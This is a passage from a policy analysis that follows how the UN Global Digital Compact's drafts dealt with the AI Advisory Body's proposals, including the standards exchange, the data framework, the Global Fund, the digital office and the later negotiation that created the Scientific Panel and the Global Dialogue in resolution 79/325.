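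Negotiators had drafted clauses on all five subjects before the Advisory Body published its final report, so they were not cutting down its proposals.

### The standards exchange

A technical standard is an agreed specification, such as a method for testing how often an AI system makes mistakes. ITU, the engineers' association IEEE, and ISO and IEC, which write industrial standards together, had three AI standards among them in 2018. By mid-2024 they had 117, according to the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence. Some set out narrow technical checks and others broad ethical principles, and the two kinds often use the same words differently. Few cover energy use. Businesses, including small firms in developing countries, told the Advisory Body that inconsistent standards raised their costs.

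In recommendation 3, the Advisory Body proposed an exchange where standards organisations, companies, civil society and members of the scientific panel would keep a register of definitions and standards, debate them, and look for gaps. It did not want the UN to write more standards. ITU, ISO/IEC and IEEE could start with a joint summit and repeat it every year. The Advisory Body also thought a future AI agency could check compliance against agreed safety standards.

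In paragraph 58 of the Compact, governments only "call on" standards organisations to collaborate on AI standards. No draft included a standards exchange, and the call became weaker during drafting. The zero draft called for the "harmonization" of standards, or making their requirements the same. From Rev. 2 on, the text called for "interoperable" standards, which can differ as long as they work together. Rev. 2 also named the World Standards Cooperation, a partnership of ITU, ISO and IEC, as a channel for the work, but the co-facilitators removed the name in Rev. 3.

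The General Assembly has no authority over ISO or IEEE, which are not UN bodies, so it could hardly have done more than call on them to collaborate. But it could have asked the Secretary-General to host an exchange and invite them. The request to collaborate was also very easy to meet, because ITU, ISO and IEC already had a partnership they could have pointed to on the day the Assembly adopted the Compact.

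### The data framework

The Advisory Body called the market for AI training data a "wild west", in which developers take what they can and sign exclusive contracts for the rest. Many countries have little data to sell or use. In health care, about half of the leading data sets came from a dozen organisations, ten of them in North America.

Recommendation 6 called for a global framework for AI training data. The UN Commission on International Trade Law, which drafts model commercial laws, might start the process. Negotiators would agree on definitions and principles, set standards for recording where training data comes from, and develop ways to share it. One way was the data trust, in which trustees manage access to data on terms set by its owners. For example, a group of farmers could let one developer use their crop records for one purpose and keep their legal rights. The Advisory Body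 did not ask for a treaty or for new data rights. It thought model contracts might be enough, and it left competition law to national authorities.

The nearest thing in the Compact is paragraph 48, which belongs to the objective on data governance and covers data of every kind. Its drafts show a retreat in procedure:

- In the zero draft, governments invited two UN commissions, one on statistics and the other on science and technology for development, to convene talks on data definitions and standards.
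- In Rev. 1, which Digital Watch reproduced, two co-facilitators would open talks in the General Assembly within a year, with the aim of agreeing on an international framework by 2030.
- In Rev. 2, the co-facilitators would not have to begin until the Assembly's 81st session, and the goal had become "arrangements" instead of a framework.
- In Rev. 3, governments dropped the Assembly talks and asked the Commission on Science and Technology for Development to set up a working group.

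Rev. 1 would thus have given data much the same procedure that governments kept for the Panel and the Dialogue, with two ambassadors and a negotiation among all member states. Governments dropped that plan for data. The working group can recommend principles, ways to make national data systems compatible, and options for sharing benefits and moving data across borders, but the Assembly has not committed to negotiate on any of them.

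Bot Populi, an online publication on digital justice, gave September 2026, when the 81st session opened, as the date for the group's recommendations. But governments encouraged the group to report "by no later than" that session, which runs until September 2027, so the group still had time in December 2026. Its mandate does not mention AI training data. Members can discuss it as a kind of data, but a report that left it out would still fulfil paragraph 48.

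### The capacity development network

In recommendation 4, the Advisory Body proposed linking training and research centres, with at least one or two in each region of the world. The centres would train officials, offer fellowships, and run "sandboxes", controlled settings for trying out AI systems. They would also lend one another computing time, because expensive machines often stand idle. The members called this a "distributed-CERN", after the European particle physics laboratory, and thought an existing Swiss initiative could provide the first few centres.

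They supported the case with a survey of more than 120 experts in August 2024. Of those who gave a view, 46 per cent thought that AI would probably bring major progress on the SDGs within three years in richer countries, and only 21 per cent thought so for poorer ones. Most of the experts attributed this gap to a lack of infrastructure, computing power and training. The survey covered only benefits, so it can't show whether AI would do more good than harm in either group.

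Paragraphs 60 to 62 of the Compact cover the same needs. In them, governments encourage international partnerships and promise to use existing mechanisms and to promote cooperation between richer and poorer countries and among poorer ones. The paragraphs do not mention a network.

In these paragraphs, the zero draft and Rev. 1 named three existing programmes that should provide what countries need: ITU's AI for Good, UNESCO's assessments of how ready countries are for AI, and the World Health Organization's digital health work. In Rev. 2, the United Nations draft of 26 June, the co-facilitators deleted the names and added open AI models, open training data and "affordable" computing power to the list of needs.

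The network reappeared in July 2025, in a report on financing that Guterres wrote for the Assembly under paragraph 63. He invited states to create centres and offer them to a network that the UN would support. This resembles recommendation 4 in outline, but it depends on states volunteering. He also listed work that UN agencies were already doing without a network, such as ITU's AI Skills Coalition, which has 50 partners. He wrote that such programmes needed steadier funding and better coordination.

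### The Global Fund

The Advisory Body wanted a fund "to put a floor under the AI divide". The fund would pay for shared computers to train small and medium-sized models, such as a system that advises farmers in their own language, and for testing tools and data sets that companies had no commercial reason to produce. The Advisory Body did not intend it to buy poor countries the most advanced computing power, which even rich countries struggle to get. Users would pay modest fees towards the upkeep of the shared computers. Donors could give computing time or training as well as cash, and the board would include governments, companies, philanthropists, civil society and UN agencies.

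The members also hoped the fund would build habits of cooperation between countries with different AI rules, which would have to agree on common templates for the projects they shared. They described the fund as "relatively modest" but did not put a figure on it.

The Compact's negotiators had begun with a figure. The table follows the clause through the drafts.

| Draft of the Compact | What governments ask the Secretary-General to do | Money |
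|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 50(b) and 51 | Establish a Global Fund under his authority | Target of 100 million dollars at launch in 2025 |
| Rev. 1, 60 and 61 | Establish a Global Fund under his authority | 100 million dollars at launch in 2025 |
| Rev. 2, 62 | Establish a Global Fund and report on progress within 12 months | No sum |
| Rev. 3, 62 | Develop "innovative financing options" | No sum and no fund |
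| Final text, 63 | Develop "innovative voluntary financing options" that take the Advisory Body's recommendations on a fund into account | No sum |

A hundred million dollars could have paid for training many people and for some smaller shared machines, but not for a worldwide minimum of computing power. The Advisory Body knew of a company in the global South that had spent $70 million on a single three-month training run for a large language model.

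According to Digital Watch's summary of the April 2024 meeting, delegations were interested in the fund but wanted to know what it would add and cost. The co-facilitators removed the sum in June and the fund itself in July.

Governments then partly reversed the July cut. In Rev. 3, the draft that states objected to under the silence procedure, they only "invite" the Secretary-General to develop options. In the adopted paragraph they "request" that he do so, and they mention the Global Fund by name. They also added that the options should be voluntary and complement existing UN funding. The Group of 77, which was among those that objected to Rev. 3, would probably have welcomed the return of the fund's name. The words "voluntary" and "complementary" look more like reassurance for donors. No public record confirms either guess.

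#### What Guterres proposed in July 2025

Guterres responded to the request on 2 July 2025 in the UN report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building*. He proposed a Global Fund for AI with an initial commitment of 1 to 3 billion dollars, 10 to 30 times the figure in the zero draft.

The report sorts countries into five tiers. At tier 0, "AI nascent", a country has unreliable electricity and internet access, few trained people and usually no national AI strategy. At tier 4, it trains its own large models. The Stanford figures that Guterres cited suggest that many countries are near the bottom. In 2024, 59 per cent of UN members had no national AI strategy, including 84 per cent of the least developed countries.

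The fund would bring a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 within two to four years. To reach tier 1, a country needs a "minimum irreducible" capacity, meaning some skilled people, computing power, data and models, together with a national strategy and links to other countries. Guterres argued that a country at this level could attract development loans, and later private investors, so the fund could close after a fixed period.

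He did not say how many countries the money would cover. He expected most of them to be least developed, landlocked or small island states, and 92 UN members fit at least one of those categories. An equal split among all 92 would give each country between 11 and 33 million dollars. That could plausibly pay for a training centre, a modest computing cluster and help with a strategy, but not for the power stations and cables that many of these countries also lack.

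Governments had asked for "innovative" sources of money, and Guterres offered several:

- Large technology platforms could donate between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions, and exchanges for digital assets such as cryptocurrencies could do something similar.
- Donor governments could make binding pledges for 10 to 20 years, against which the fund would sell bonds and spend the proceeds at once. Gavi, an international vaccine alliance, has raised money in this way.
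- Creditors could cancel a poor country's debt if its government spent an equivalent amount on AI.
- Development banks could add loans to the fund's grants.

The contribution from technology platforms is the boldest of these and the least certain. Raising 1 billion dollars would take 2 trillion dollars of transactions at the higher rate and 10 trillion at the lower. Guterres compared the idea to an airline ticket charge that has raised over 2.5 billion dollars for global health since 2006. That is roughly 130 million a year, so even an equally successful scheme would need more than seven years to reach his minimum. He also stressed that the contribution would be a donation, not a tax, so any platform could stop paying.

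The other options have limits too. Bonds make money pledged by donors available sooner, but they still depend on donors making those pledges. A debt swap gives a government less relief than it appears to, because the government must spend the savings on AI. Guterres acknowledged that private lenders and investors avoid tier 0 countries because they see little prospect of a return. The report's most market-based ideas would therefore work only after a country had acquired the minimum capacity that the fund was supposed to pay for. For the poorest countries, he expected to rely on ordinary grants from governments and philanthropists.

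Alongside the fund, he proposed two cheaper measures. One was a platform where donors would compare their plans, perhaps every quarter, and agree on how to measure results. The other was a service to match countries with in-kind contributions such as computing credits, which companies might provide below the market price in return for "access to emerging markets and talent pools". Such deals could leave a country dependent on one supplier, and the Advisory Body had wanted a fund partly to reduce the power of a few large firms.

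Some of the evidence for help in kind is weak. According to the report, over 87 per cent of graduates of a German course for officials "have implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". Individual officials rarely implement a national strategy, and the report gives no source for the figure.

#### The case for another fund

Other donors had already announced much larger sums. A summit on AI in Africa resolved in 2025 to set up a 60 billion dollar fund, and the EU launched a plan to invest 200 billion euros. Guterres answered that several announcements did not make clear where the money would come from, and that a significant share of the existing funds was meant for particular countries or subregions. Even if the African fund reached all 54 African states, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might get nothing.

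This is a reasonable case for filling a gap, though the gap is smaller than the word "global" in the fund's name suggests. Guterres himself listed risks of creating a new fund, including duplicated administration and competition between funds. He pointed to climate finance, where having many separate funds had caused trouble. The donors' platform would address those risks directly and would not need a billion dollars, so governments could accept it without creating the fund.

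Governments had asked in paragraph 63 for options to consider, which did not oblige them to choose any. *Objective 5.9*, the United Nations web page that tracks the paragraph, lists the submission of the report as the milestone and marks it as completed. A government can therefore count this commitment as met even if nobody has contributed any money.

Guterres was still asking for the fund in February 2026, after the 2025 launch date set in the zero draft had passed. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, he called for 3 billion dollars, the top of his own range, according to Global Issues' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund to ensure AI benefits* (2026). He said that the future of AI could not be "left to the whims of a few billionaires".

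### From an AI office to a digital office

Recommendation 7 was to create a small AI office in the UN Secretariat, reporting to the Secretary-General. UN agencies would lend some of the staff. The office would support the other new bodies, keep in touch with companies, civil society and academics, and advise the Secretary-General, so that the UN could speak "with one voice" on AI. In its first year, the Advisory Body wanted the office to recruit the scientific panel, help set up the standards exchange and design the fund, which was to pay for its first projects within six months of opening. The members suggested starting the policy dialogue with a comparison of how countries define unacceptable risks from AI.

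Governments were already discussing a different office, which covered all digital technology from the zero draft onwards and would absorb the technology envoy's office from Rev. 1. In Rev. 2, governments "commit to establishing" a "lean office", but in Rev. 3 and paragraph 72 of the Compact, they only request a proposal for one, after consultations with member states. The proposal had to cover staff, resources, location and how the mandate would be renewed.

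This promise was worded more weakly than the one to establish the Panel, but governments acted on it sooner. The Assembly approved the office on 24 December 2024, 93 days after it adopted the Compact and eight months before it set up the Panel. The envoy's office became the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies on 1 January 2025, according to the United Nations' *A new UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies* (2025). The new office's *Who we are* gives the founding resolution as 79/258, and CADE's *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies established* confirms that it followed from paragraph 72 and a proposal by the Secretary-General. The United Nations' tracking page, *Follow-up and review action 10*, gives the end of 2025 as the UN's deadline for this step.

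The Assembly acted quickly because it was making an existing office permanent. The envoy's office already had staff, a budget and work to do, which gave this recommendation a bigger head start than any of the others.

The new office does part of what the Advisory Body wanted. It leads the UN's work on AI financing and later took on some of the support for the Panel and the Dialogue. But it is also responsible for following up the rest of the Compact, from internet access to online safety, so it has to divide its attention between AI and other issues. The broader remit also has an advantage, because many obstacles to using AI in poor countries, such as bad connections and missing data, are not specific to AI. The Advisory Body had made the same point when it called for investment in basic digital infrastructure.

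### The agency that nobody proposed

The Advisory Body decided against recommending an international AI agency, but it described what one might do if the risks grew. The agency could set safety standards and check that states complied with their obligations. It could monitor AI systems that threatened international peace or could lead to grave violations of human rights, investigate reports of misuse, and coordinate emergency responses. It could also help countries share the peaceful benefits of AI.

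The members looked for models beyond the nuclear inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency:

- The International Civil Aviation Organization sets safety rules that national authorities apply. A country that ignores them risks losing access to foreign markets. But civil aircraft are easy to tell from military ones, whereas a general-purpose AI model can serve both purposes.
- The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded in 1989 to fight money laundering, has no treaty behind it. Its members review one another, and those that fall short suffer in reputation.
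- In 1975, limits on gene-splicing tied the precautions for each experiment to its estimated risk. Where researchers could not guarantee containment, the rules essentially prohibited the work.

The task force is the most useful of these for AI, since it suggests that governments could start checking compliance without first negotiating a treaty. Waiting for a treaty may take too long. In the Advisory Body's account, the comprehensive ban on chemical weapons came in 1993, 94 years after the first convention, and few people in the field expect governments to have that long to act on AI.

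The Advisory Body suggested some warning signs that might justify an agency. These included uncontrollable systems, systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state, and signs of "superintelligence", which the Body said did not exist in 2024. It wanted the scientific panel to commission research on the question for the panel's quarterly digests.

The Compact does not mention an agency, and neither do the AI objectives in its zero draft and first three revisions. Governments also left out the quarterly digests, so nobody has a duty to watch for the warning signs, though the Panel is allowed to. Delegates at the Dialogue can discuss stronger measures, such as a ban on AI systems that nobody can contain, which the Advisory Body had listed as a possible topic.

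### Why governments chose the Panel and the Dialogue

Cost is a good explanation for what happened to the fund but a poor one for the standards exchange, because a register and a yearly meeting would hardly have cost more than the Dialogue. The Assembly also created the digital office despite the cost of permanent staff.

Governments may also have avoided subjects on which other organisations were already working. ITU, ISO and IEEE worked on standards, and half a dozen UN agencies worked on capacity-building. But governments promised the Dialogue even though it also had competitors, including ITU's meetings on AI governance.

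A better explanation is that the Assembly could set up the Panel and the Dialogue largely by itself. It could schedule a meeting and tell the Secretary-General to find scientists, and it could also make the envoy's office permanent. But it had no power to make ISO join an exchange, universities share their computers or donors pay into a fund. It could easily have created the fund anyway, but an empty one would have been embarrassing to keep.

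This explanation doesn't fit the data framework, because the Assembly could have opened the negotiation that Rev. 1 described. Disagreement among governments over the substance is the likelier obstacle. Rules on data affect trade, privacy law and the business of the largest technology companies, and the talks were meant to produce common standards. The Panel and the Dialogue, by contrast, require no government to change a law or pay for anything beyond the UN's ordinary costs.

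Having a detailed clause early on made little difference to whether a proposal survived. Rev. 1 gave the fund a name, a sum, a launch date and a list of tasks, but governments later dropped it. They kept the Panel and the Dialogue, even though Rev. 1 had no reporting schedule for the Panel and temporarily turned the Dialogue into a contact group.

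## The clause that ordered a second negotiation

In paragraph 56 governments promised two bodies without saying how anyone would set them up. Paragraph 57 deals with that in one long sentence of pure procedure, which ITU reproduces in full:

- The President of the General Assembly starts the process by appointing two co-facilitators.
- The President must do this during the Assembly's 79th session, which ran from September 2024 to September 2025.
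- One co-facilitator comes from a developed country and the other from a developing country.
- The co-facilitators "identify" terms of reference and modalities for both bodies through "an intergovernmental process", which means that states negotiate them. They must also consult other stakeholders, who have no vote.
- The General Assembly adopts the result.

The time limit applies only to the appointment of the co-facilitators. The President could have named them in the last week of the session, and states could then have negotiated for years without violating the text. Governments did set deadlines elsewhere in the Compact, asking for the financing options in paragraph 63 and the plan for a digital office in paragraph 72 before the same session ended. But both were instructions to the Secretary-General, which are easier to give than a promise to agree among themselves by a certain date.

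The Compact did not say what would happen if the negotiation failed. Had the talks collapsed, the promise in paragraph 56 would have remained unfulfilled, with nobody responsible for carrying it out.

### From consultation to negotiation

The plan included a second negotiation from the beginning, but what it had to settle and who would settle it changed between April and July 2024.

| Draft of the Compact | Choice of co-facilitators | How they work | Rules for the panel | Rules for the dialogue |
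|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 50(a) | No condition | In consultation with stakeholders | Terms of reference and modalities | Modalities only |
| Rev. 1, 54 | No condition | Consult states and other stakeholders | Terms of reference and modalities | Modalities only, for a contact group |
| Rev. 2, 55 | No condition | Consult states and other stakeholders | Terms of reference and modalities for "composition, functioning and review" | The same as for the panel |
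| Rev. 3, 56 | One from a developed and one from a developing country | Intergovernmental process, with consultations with stakeholders | Terms of reference and modalities for "establishment and functioning" | The same as for the panel |
| Final text, 57 | As in Rev. 3 | As in Rev. 3 | As in Rev. 3 | As in Rev. 3 |

The United Nations zero draft stated the dialogue's purpose in the clause that promised it, so the dialogue needed only modalities, such as dates and places. In Rev. 2 the co-facilitators added terms of reference. This addition became important in the next draft, when they deleted the purpose and left the second negotiation to decide what the dialogue was for.

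Rev. 2 would also have required governments to agree on how to review the two bodies. Surasky counted the loss of "composition, functioning and review" among the changes that made the Compact's commitments less precise. He was right about "review", since the later wording would have let states create both bodies without planning to review them. The loss of "composition" hardly matters, because states have to decide who sits on a panel in order to establish it.

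The biggest change in Rev. 3, the United Nations draft of 11 July, was the "intergovernmental process". From this draft on, states would negotiate, while other stakeholders would give opinions. Under the two previous drafts, the co-facilitators would have consulted "Member States and other relevant stakeholders", with no distinction between them. A co-facilitator could therefore have given a university or a company much the same hearing as a government, although only states could have adopted the final resolution.

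The rule about a developed and a developing country had been in the paragraph on data governance since Rev. 1. The co-facilitators added it to the AI paragraph in Rev. 3, when they dropped the data negotiation.

The paragraph came through the talks that followed July's broken silence with only slight changes of wording.

### Which resolution created the two bodies

In the preamble of resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly recalled that in the Compact it had "decided to establish" the Panel and initiate the Dialogue, but the Compact's wording is "We therefore commit to". Governments knew the difference between committing and deciding, because in paragraph 74 they wrote "We decide to convene" the High-level review. In paragraph 57 they also asked for rules on the "establishment" of the Panel, which would make little sense if the Panel already existed.

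Resolution 79/325 created both bodies. The word "Establishes" appears in its numbered paragraphs, where the Assembly acts, and not in the preamble, which only gives background. The United Nations therefore dates the Panel to 26 August 2025 on its web page.

The wording used to describe the Compact had grown stronger over the months. In their first letter to delegations, in December 2024, the new co-facilitators, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2024), wrote accurately that leaders had "committed to" the two bodies. By February, the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) said that the Assembly had "mandated the establishment" of both. The word "decided" was in the text by June at the latest, when the UN General Assembly draft called Rev. 2 came out.

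This may have been just loose paraphrase, since the elements paper also credits the Compact with asking for "capability" assessments, a word that does not appear in paragraph 56. But "decided" was convenient for anyone who wanted the negotiation to succeed, because a delegation can argue that it is too early to fulfil a promise, while reopening a decision looks obstructive.

The Panel did not exist between September 2024 and August 2025, so the Secretary-General could not recruit members to it. He could have gathered another group of experts on his own authority, as he had with the Advisory Body, but it would not have been the Assembly's panel. A state that wants to change or abolish the Panel or the Dialogue must now seek a new resolution to replace 79/325, but does not need to change the Compact. Abolishing either body would be lawful but awkward, because the promise in paragraph 56 of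 the Compact would still stand.

The second negotiation also matters for the states that rejected the Pact. Russia and Argentina distanced themselves from it in 2024, so if one of its annexes had created the bodies, they could have said they never accepted them. That argument is harder to make about resolution 79/325, because neither state asked for a vote on it.

### From January to August 2025

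On 8 November 2024, 47 days after the Assembly adopted the Compact, Philémon Yang of Cameroon, the President of the 79th session, announced that he had appointed the UN ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain, Maritza Chan Valverde and Héctor José Gómez Hernández.

The table follows the official United Nations calendar, with the silence procedure and the adoption added.

| Date (2025) | Step |
|---|---|
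| 17 January | First consultation with states |
| 1 to 21 February | Written inputs from organisations |
| 18 February | Consultation with stakeholders |
| 19 February | Second consultation with states |
| 28 February | Elements paper |
| 14 March | Third consultation with states, on the elements paper |
| 19 March | Zero draft of the resolution |
| 1 April to 12 May | Five readings of the zero draft |
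| 2 April | Information session with stakeholders |
| 15 May | Rev. 1, followed by three readings up to 28 May |
| 4 June | Rev. 2, followed by a consultation on 11 June |
| 24 June | Rev. 3 |
| 17 July | Rev. 4, under silence procedure until the next day |
| 26 August | Adoption without a vote |

It took 160 days to get from the zero draft to adoption. The whole Compact, with its five objectives, had taken 174.

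The negotiators needed that time partly because paragraph 57 left them so much to design. They went through three ways of choosing the Panel in eleven weeks. CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* describes a committee of 20 experts, whom the Secretary-General would appoint, and a committee of 40, whom the Assembly would elect. In Rev. 1, a separate appointment committee would select a single panel of 40, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*. In Rev. 2, the Secretary-General would recommend 40 people for the Assembly to appoint, and that arrangement lasted.

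Every stakeholder event on the calendar took place by 2 April, before any of the four revisions. The UN listed the last one as an "information session", but Article 19's *Written Follow-Up from 2 April 2025 UN Stakeholder Consultation* (2025), which organisations sent to the co-facilitators two days later, describes it as a consultation. The co-facilitators had met the requirement in paragraph 57, which did not oblige them to consult anyone about the later drafts.

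In *Final Stretch, High Stakes*, published on 17 June 2025, Global Partners Digital welcomed Rev. 1 but called Rev. 2 a "clear regression" because it gave states more control over appointments to the Panel and cut stakeholders' part in the Dialogue to a single plenary segment. The Group of 77 and China had told the other delegations that they could not support the draft, and they wanted more help for developing countries in writing their own AI policies and laws.

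On 17 July, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) put Rev. 4 under silence procedure until 1 p.m. the following day, which left about a day, compared with four for Rev. 3 of the Compact. The silence probably did not hold, because the adopted text differs from Rev. 4. For example, Rev. 4 dropped the instruction that the Secretary-General give "due consideration" to candidates nominated by states. Those words were in Rev. 3 and are in the final resolution, so somebody must have asked for them back.

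The other late change concerned what should follow the first two Dialogues. According to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025), Rev. 3 provided for a future Assembly resolution on AI governance, but this proved contentious. Rev. 4 reduced it to a declaration, and the final text reduced it again to "common understandings".

The President submitted the finished draft himself, and the Assembly adopted it about two weeks before the session closed. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025) presented the consensus as a sign of broad international support. Spain had good reason to praise the consensus because it had helped produce it.

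### Was it wise to wait?

The argument for deferring the design is that governments could not have agreed on one by September 2024. Several had wanted more discussion first, or the Advisory Body's final report. Paragraph 57 let them agree in principle to a Panel without giving up their positions on its size, membership and reports. By the first consultation in January, the Advisory Body's proposals had been available to every delegation for almost four months.

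The claim that paragraph 57 saved the AI clauses is an inference, because no negotiator has publicly said so. The zero draft already provided for a second negotiation, so deferral was not a compromise reached under pressure in July. Pressure did increase the amount deferred. The co-facilitators removed the Panel's reports and the Dialogue's purpose from paragraph 56, leaving the later negotiation to supply them, which it did.

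The obvious risk was that governments would change in the meantime. Donald Trump won the American presidential election three days before Yang announced the co-facilitators, and took office three days after their first consultation. Under Joe Biden, the United States had been unenthusiastic about new institutions but had accepted the Compact. In February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the Panel's members, it was openly hostile. The American representative demanded a recorded vote and called both bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Philippine newspaper Inquirer quoted another remark: "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies".

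American hostility did limited damage. The Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against. In August 2025, the United States had not asked for a vote on resolution 79/325, though it was willing to vote alone. At the same meeting, it cast the only vote against a text on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

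Even if governments had settled the panel's design in the Compact itself in 2024, the United States would probably still have objected. The members' terms began 170 days after the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325. If finding 40 experts had taken the same 170 days after the Compact's adoption, the terms would have begun on 11 March 2025, seven weeks into the new US administration.

The harm from deferring decisions was clearer in the second round of negotiations, when delegations fought over matters that the Compact had seemed to settle. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, described the talks in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in June 2026. The most contentious issue he describes is the Panel's independence from governments. His side wanted a larger part in nominating experts and a "tenuous link"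 through which states could give the Panel administrative guidance. Richer countries "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence, though "fervently" is the word of a negotiator on the other side. Still, his side's request was modest, which suggests that governments were limited in what they could ask for because they had put "Independent" in the Panel's name a year earlier, in 2024.

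Governments agreed more easily that the Panel needed protection from large technology companies. They were also wary of UN agencies, which Oweke accuses of lobbying governments to expand their mandates at one another's expense. That wariness helps to explain why states ran the second negotiation themselves. They could have asked the Secretary-General for a proposal, as they did for the digital office. That would probably have been quicker, but officials with an interest in running the Panel would have written the first draft.

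The delay also pushed back the first Dialogue. The zero draft of March 2025 scheduled it for that September, but by Rev. 2 the September meeting had become a side event and the first full Dialogue had moved to 2026.

Oweke's harshest criticism is that governments could not agree on detailed principles for the Panel and adopted a "vague" resolution out of expediency. They did not specify who would write the Panel's rules of procedure, whereas in the IPCC a plenary of all member states decides them. The negotiation was supposed to settle what the Compact had deferred, but it left part of that to the scientists. In February 2026 the British representative urged the new members to "agree between themselves" on how to write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish what they decided.

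## The questions left open and how they were answered

In resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly answered most of the questions that governments had left open in the Compact. The resolution has a short preamble and 12 numbered paragraphs. Paragraphs 1 to 3 set out the rules for the Panel, paragraphs 4 to 8 set out the rules for the Dialogue, and the last four cover capacity-building, staff, money and review.

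The table compares the Compact with the resolution and with events up to December 2026 on 15 questions. The last column gives a judgement about whether the Compact's wording determined the answer.

| Question | The Compact | Resolution 79/325 | Record by December 2026 | Did the Compact decide it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel: size | Nothing | Para. 1: 40 members | Assembly appointed 40 on 12 February | No |
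| Panel: selection | Multidisciplinary, with "balanced geographic representation" | Para. 3: open call, list from the Secretary-General, appointment by the Assembly | More than 2,600 candidates; 117 votes to 2 for the list | Partly |
| Panel: terms | Nothing | Para. 1: three years | Terms end on 11 February 2029 | No |
| Panel: conflicts of interest | "Independent" in the name | Para. 2: full disclosure | Ukraine objected to one member | Partly |
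| Panel: reports | "Assessments" | Para. 1(a): one report a year, with thematic briefs | Preliminary report on 1 July; first briefs by November | Partly |
| Panel: approval of reports | "Independent" in the name | No approval by governments; para. 1(d): up to two exchanges with the Assembly a year | Panel released its own report | Partly |
| Dialogue: frequency | Nothing definite | Para. 5: every year, for up to two days | 6 and 7 July 2026 | No |
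| Dialogue: place | In the margins of existing UN meetings | Paras 5 and 6: Geneva and New York in turn | Geneva in 2026; New York next | Partly |
| Dialogue: chairs | Nothing | Para. 7: one from a developed and one from a developing country | El Salvador and Estonia, then Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea | No |
| Dialogue: output | Nothing | Para. 7: co-chairs' summary; para. 8: "common understandings" | 18-page summary on 8 September | No |
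| Dialogue: link to the Panel | Nothing | Paras 1(e) and 5: Panel presents its annual report | One-hour session on 6 July | No |
| Both: secretariat | "Within the United Nations" | Para. 10: support from across the UN | Four UN bodies support the Dialogue jointly | Partly |
| Both: money | Nothing | Paras 10 and 11: existing resources and voluntary contributions | Spain offered to host a Panel meeting | No |
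| Both: review | High-level review of the whole Compact | Para. 12: Assembly "may" decide then on their continuation | Review due in September 2027 | Partly |
| Both: military AI | Non-military domain only | Preamble: the same limit | Guterres raised the subject in Geneva anyway | Yes, but without a definition |

The negotiators of 2025 had nothing in the Compact to start from on seven of these questions. For some, such as the length of panel members' terms, almost any sensible answer would have worked. The form of the Dialogue's output was harder to settle, because a negotiated text would bring the UN closer to common rules on AI than a summary would.

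### Choosing 40 people

Governments promised a Panel with "balanced geographic representation" in paragraph 56(a) of the Compact. In 2025, Rev. 2 of the UN General Assembly's draft resolution omitted the phrase from its first paragraph, although it still called for "geographic and gender balance" among candidates. The co-facilitators restored the phrase in Rev. 3, but neither that draft nor the final resolution defines it.

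The possible definitions would produce very different panels of 40. Equal representation would give each of the UN's five regional groups eight seats. Allocating seats by number of states would give the African and Asia-Pacific groups about 11 each, Latin America and the Caribbean seven, Western Europe and others six, and Eastern Europe five. Allocating them by population would give the Asia-Pacific group more than half the seats.

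The negotiators set a limit instead of choosing between these definitions. Under the final text, no more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. Rev. 3 of the draft UN General Assembly resolution had limited only nationality. Rev. 4 had limited only affiliation, so one country could have had any number of members if they came from different institutions.

The nationality limit settled more than the Compact's phrase did. It guarantees at least 20 nationalities and holds the United States and China to four seats between them, although many of the leading researchers work in those two countries. But it does not guarantee any region a seat. The Western European and Others Group has more than 20 members, so a list drawn entirely from it could have met the limit, and only the vaguer requirement of balance ruled that out.

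"Representation" also could not mean a place for every country. The Panel has 40 members, so if each has one nationality, at least 153 of the UN's 193 member states have no national on it.

The Secretary-General therefore had a good deal of freedom. He chose from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. He had to give "due consideration" to people whom states nominated but did not have to prefer them. The members come from all five regions, according to the panel's *Panel Members*. In the United Nations account of the Assembly's debate, Mexico praised the list's "solid balance" and no delegation complained about its regional spread. The large gap the Compact had left here caused little open trouble in 2026.

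### The vote and the American objection

The Assembly voted on the 40 names as a single list on 12 February 2026. The UN's press coverage, Digital Watch and Newsday all report a result of 117 votes to 2, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 member states did not vote, so about 61 per cent of the membership voted in favour. Supporters included American allies in Europe and Asia, as well as Russia and China.

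The American representative objected to the Panel "as currently constituted" and accused the UN of overreach. She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not "regulate or stifle" new technology. Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue can regulate anything, since the Panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and the Dialogue has no power to make rules. The objection makes more sense as a worry about where the process might lead, because Rev. 3, an earlier draft of the resolution, included a plan for a separate General Assembly resolution on AI governance.

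Governments had explicitly promised both bodies in the Compact, and the United States now objected to the promise itself. The dispute therefore did not come from a gap in the text, and a more detailed paragraph 56 would only have given the United States more to object to.

The vote did not change the Panel's legal position, but American hostility could still make its work harder. The Panel cannot demand data from AI companies, and many of the most important ones are American. It also relies partly on voluntary contributions.

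### Independence and conflicts of interest

Ukraine abstained because it objected to one expert on the list. Its representative said the expert nominated by Russia had close links to Russian institutions and managed a leading state-owned bank, which raised "serious concerns" about a conflict of interest. Because there was a single vote on the whole list, Ukraine could not vote against this expert without voting against the other 39.

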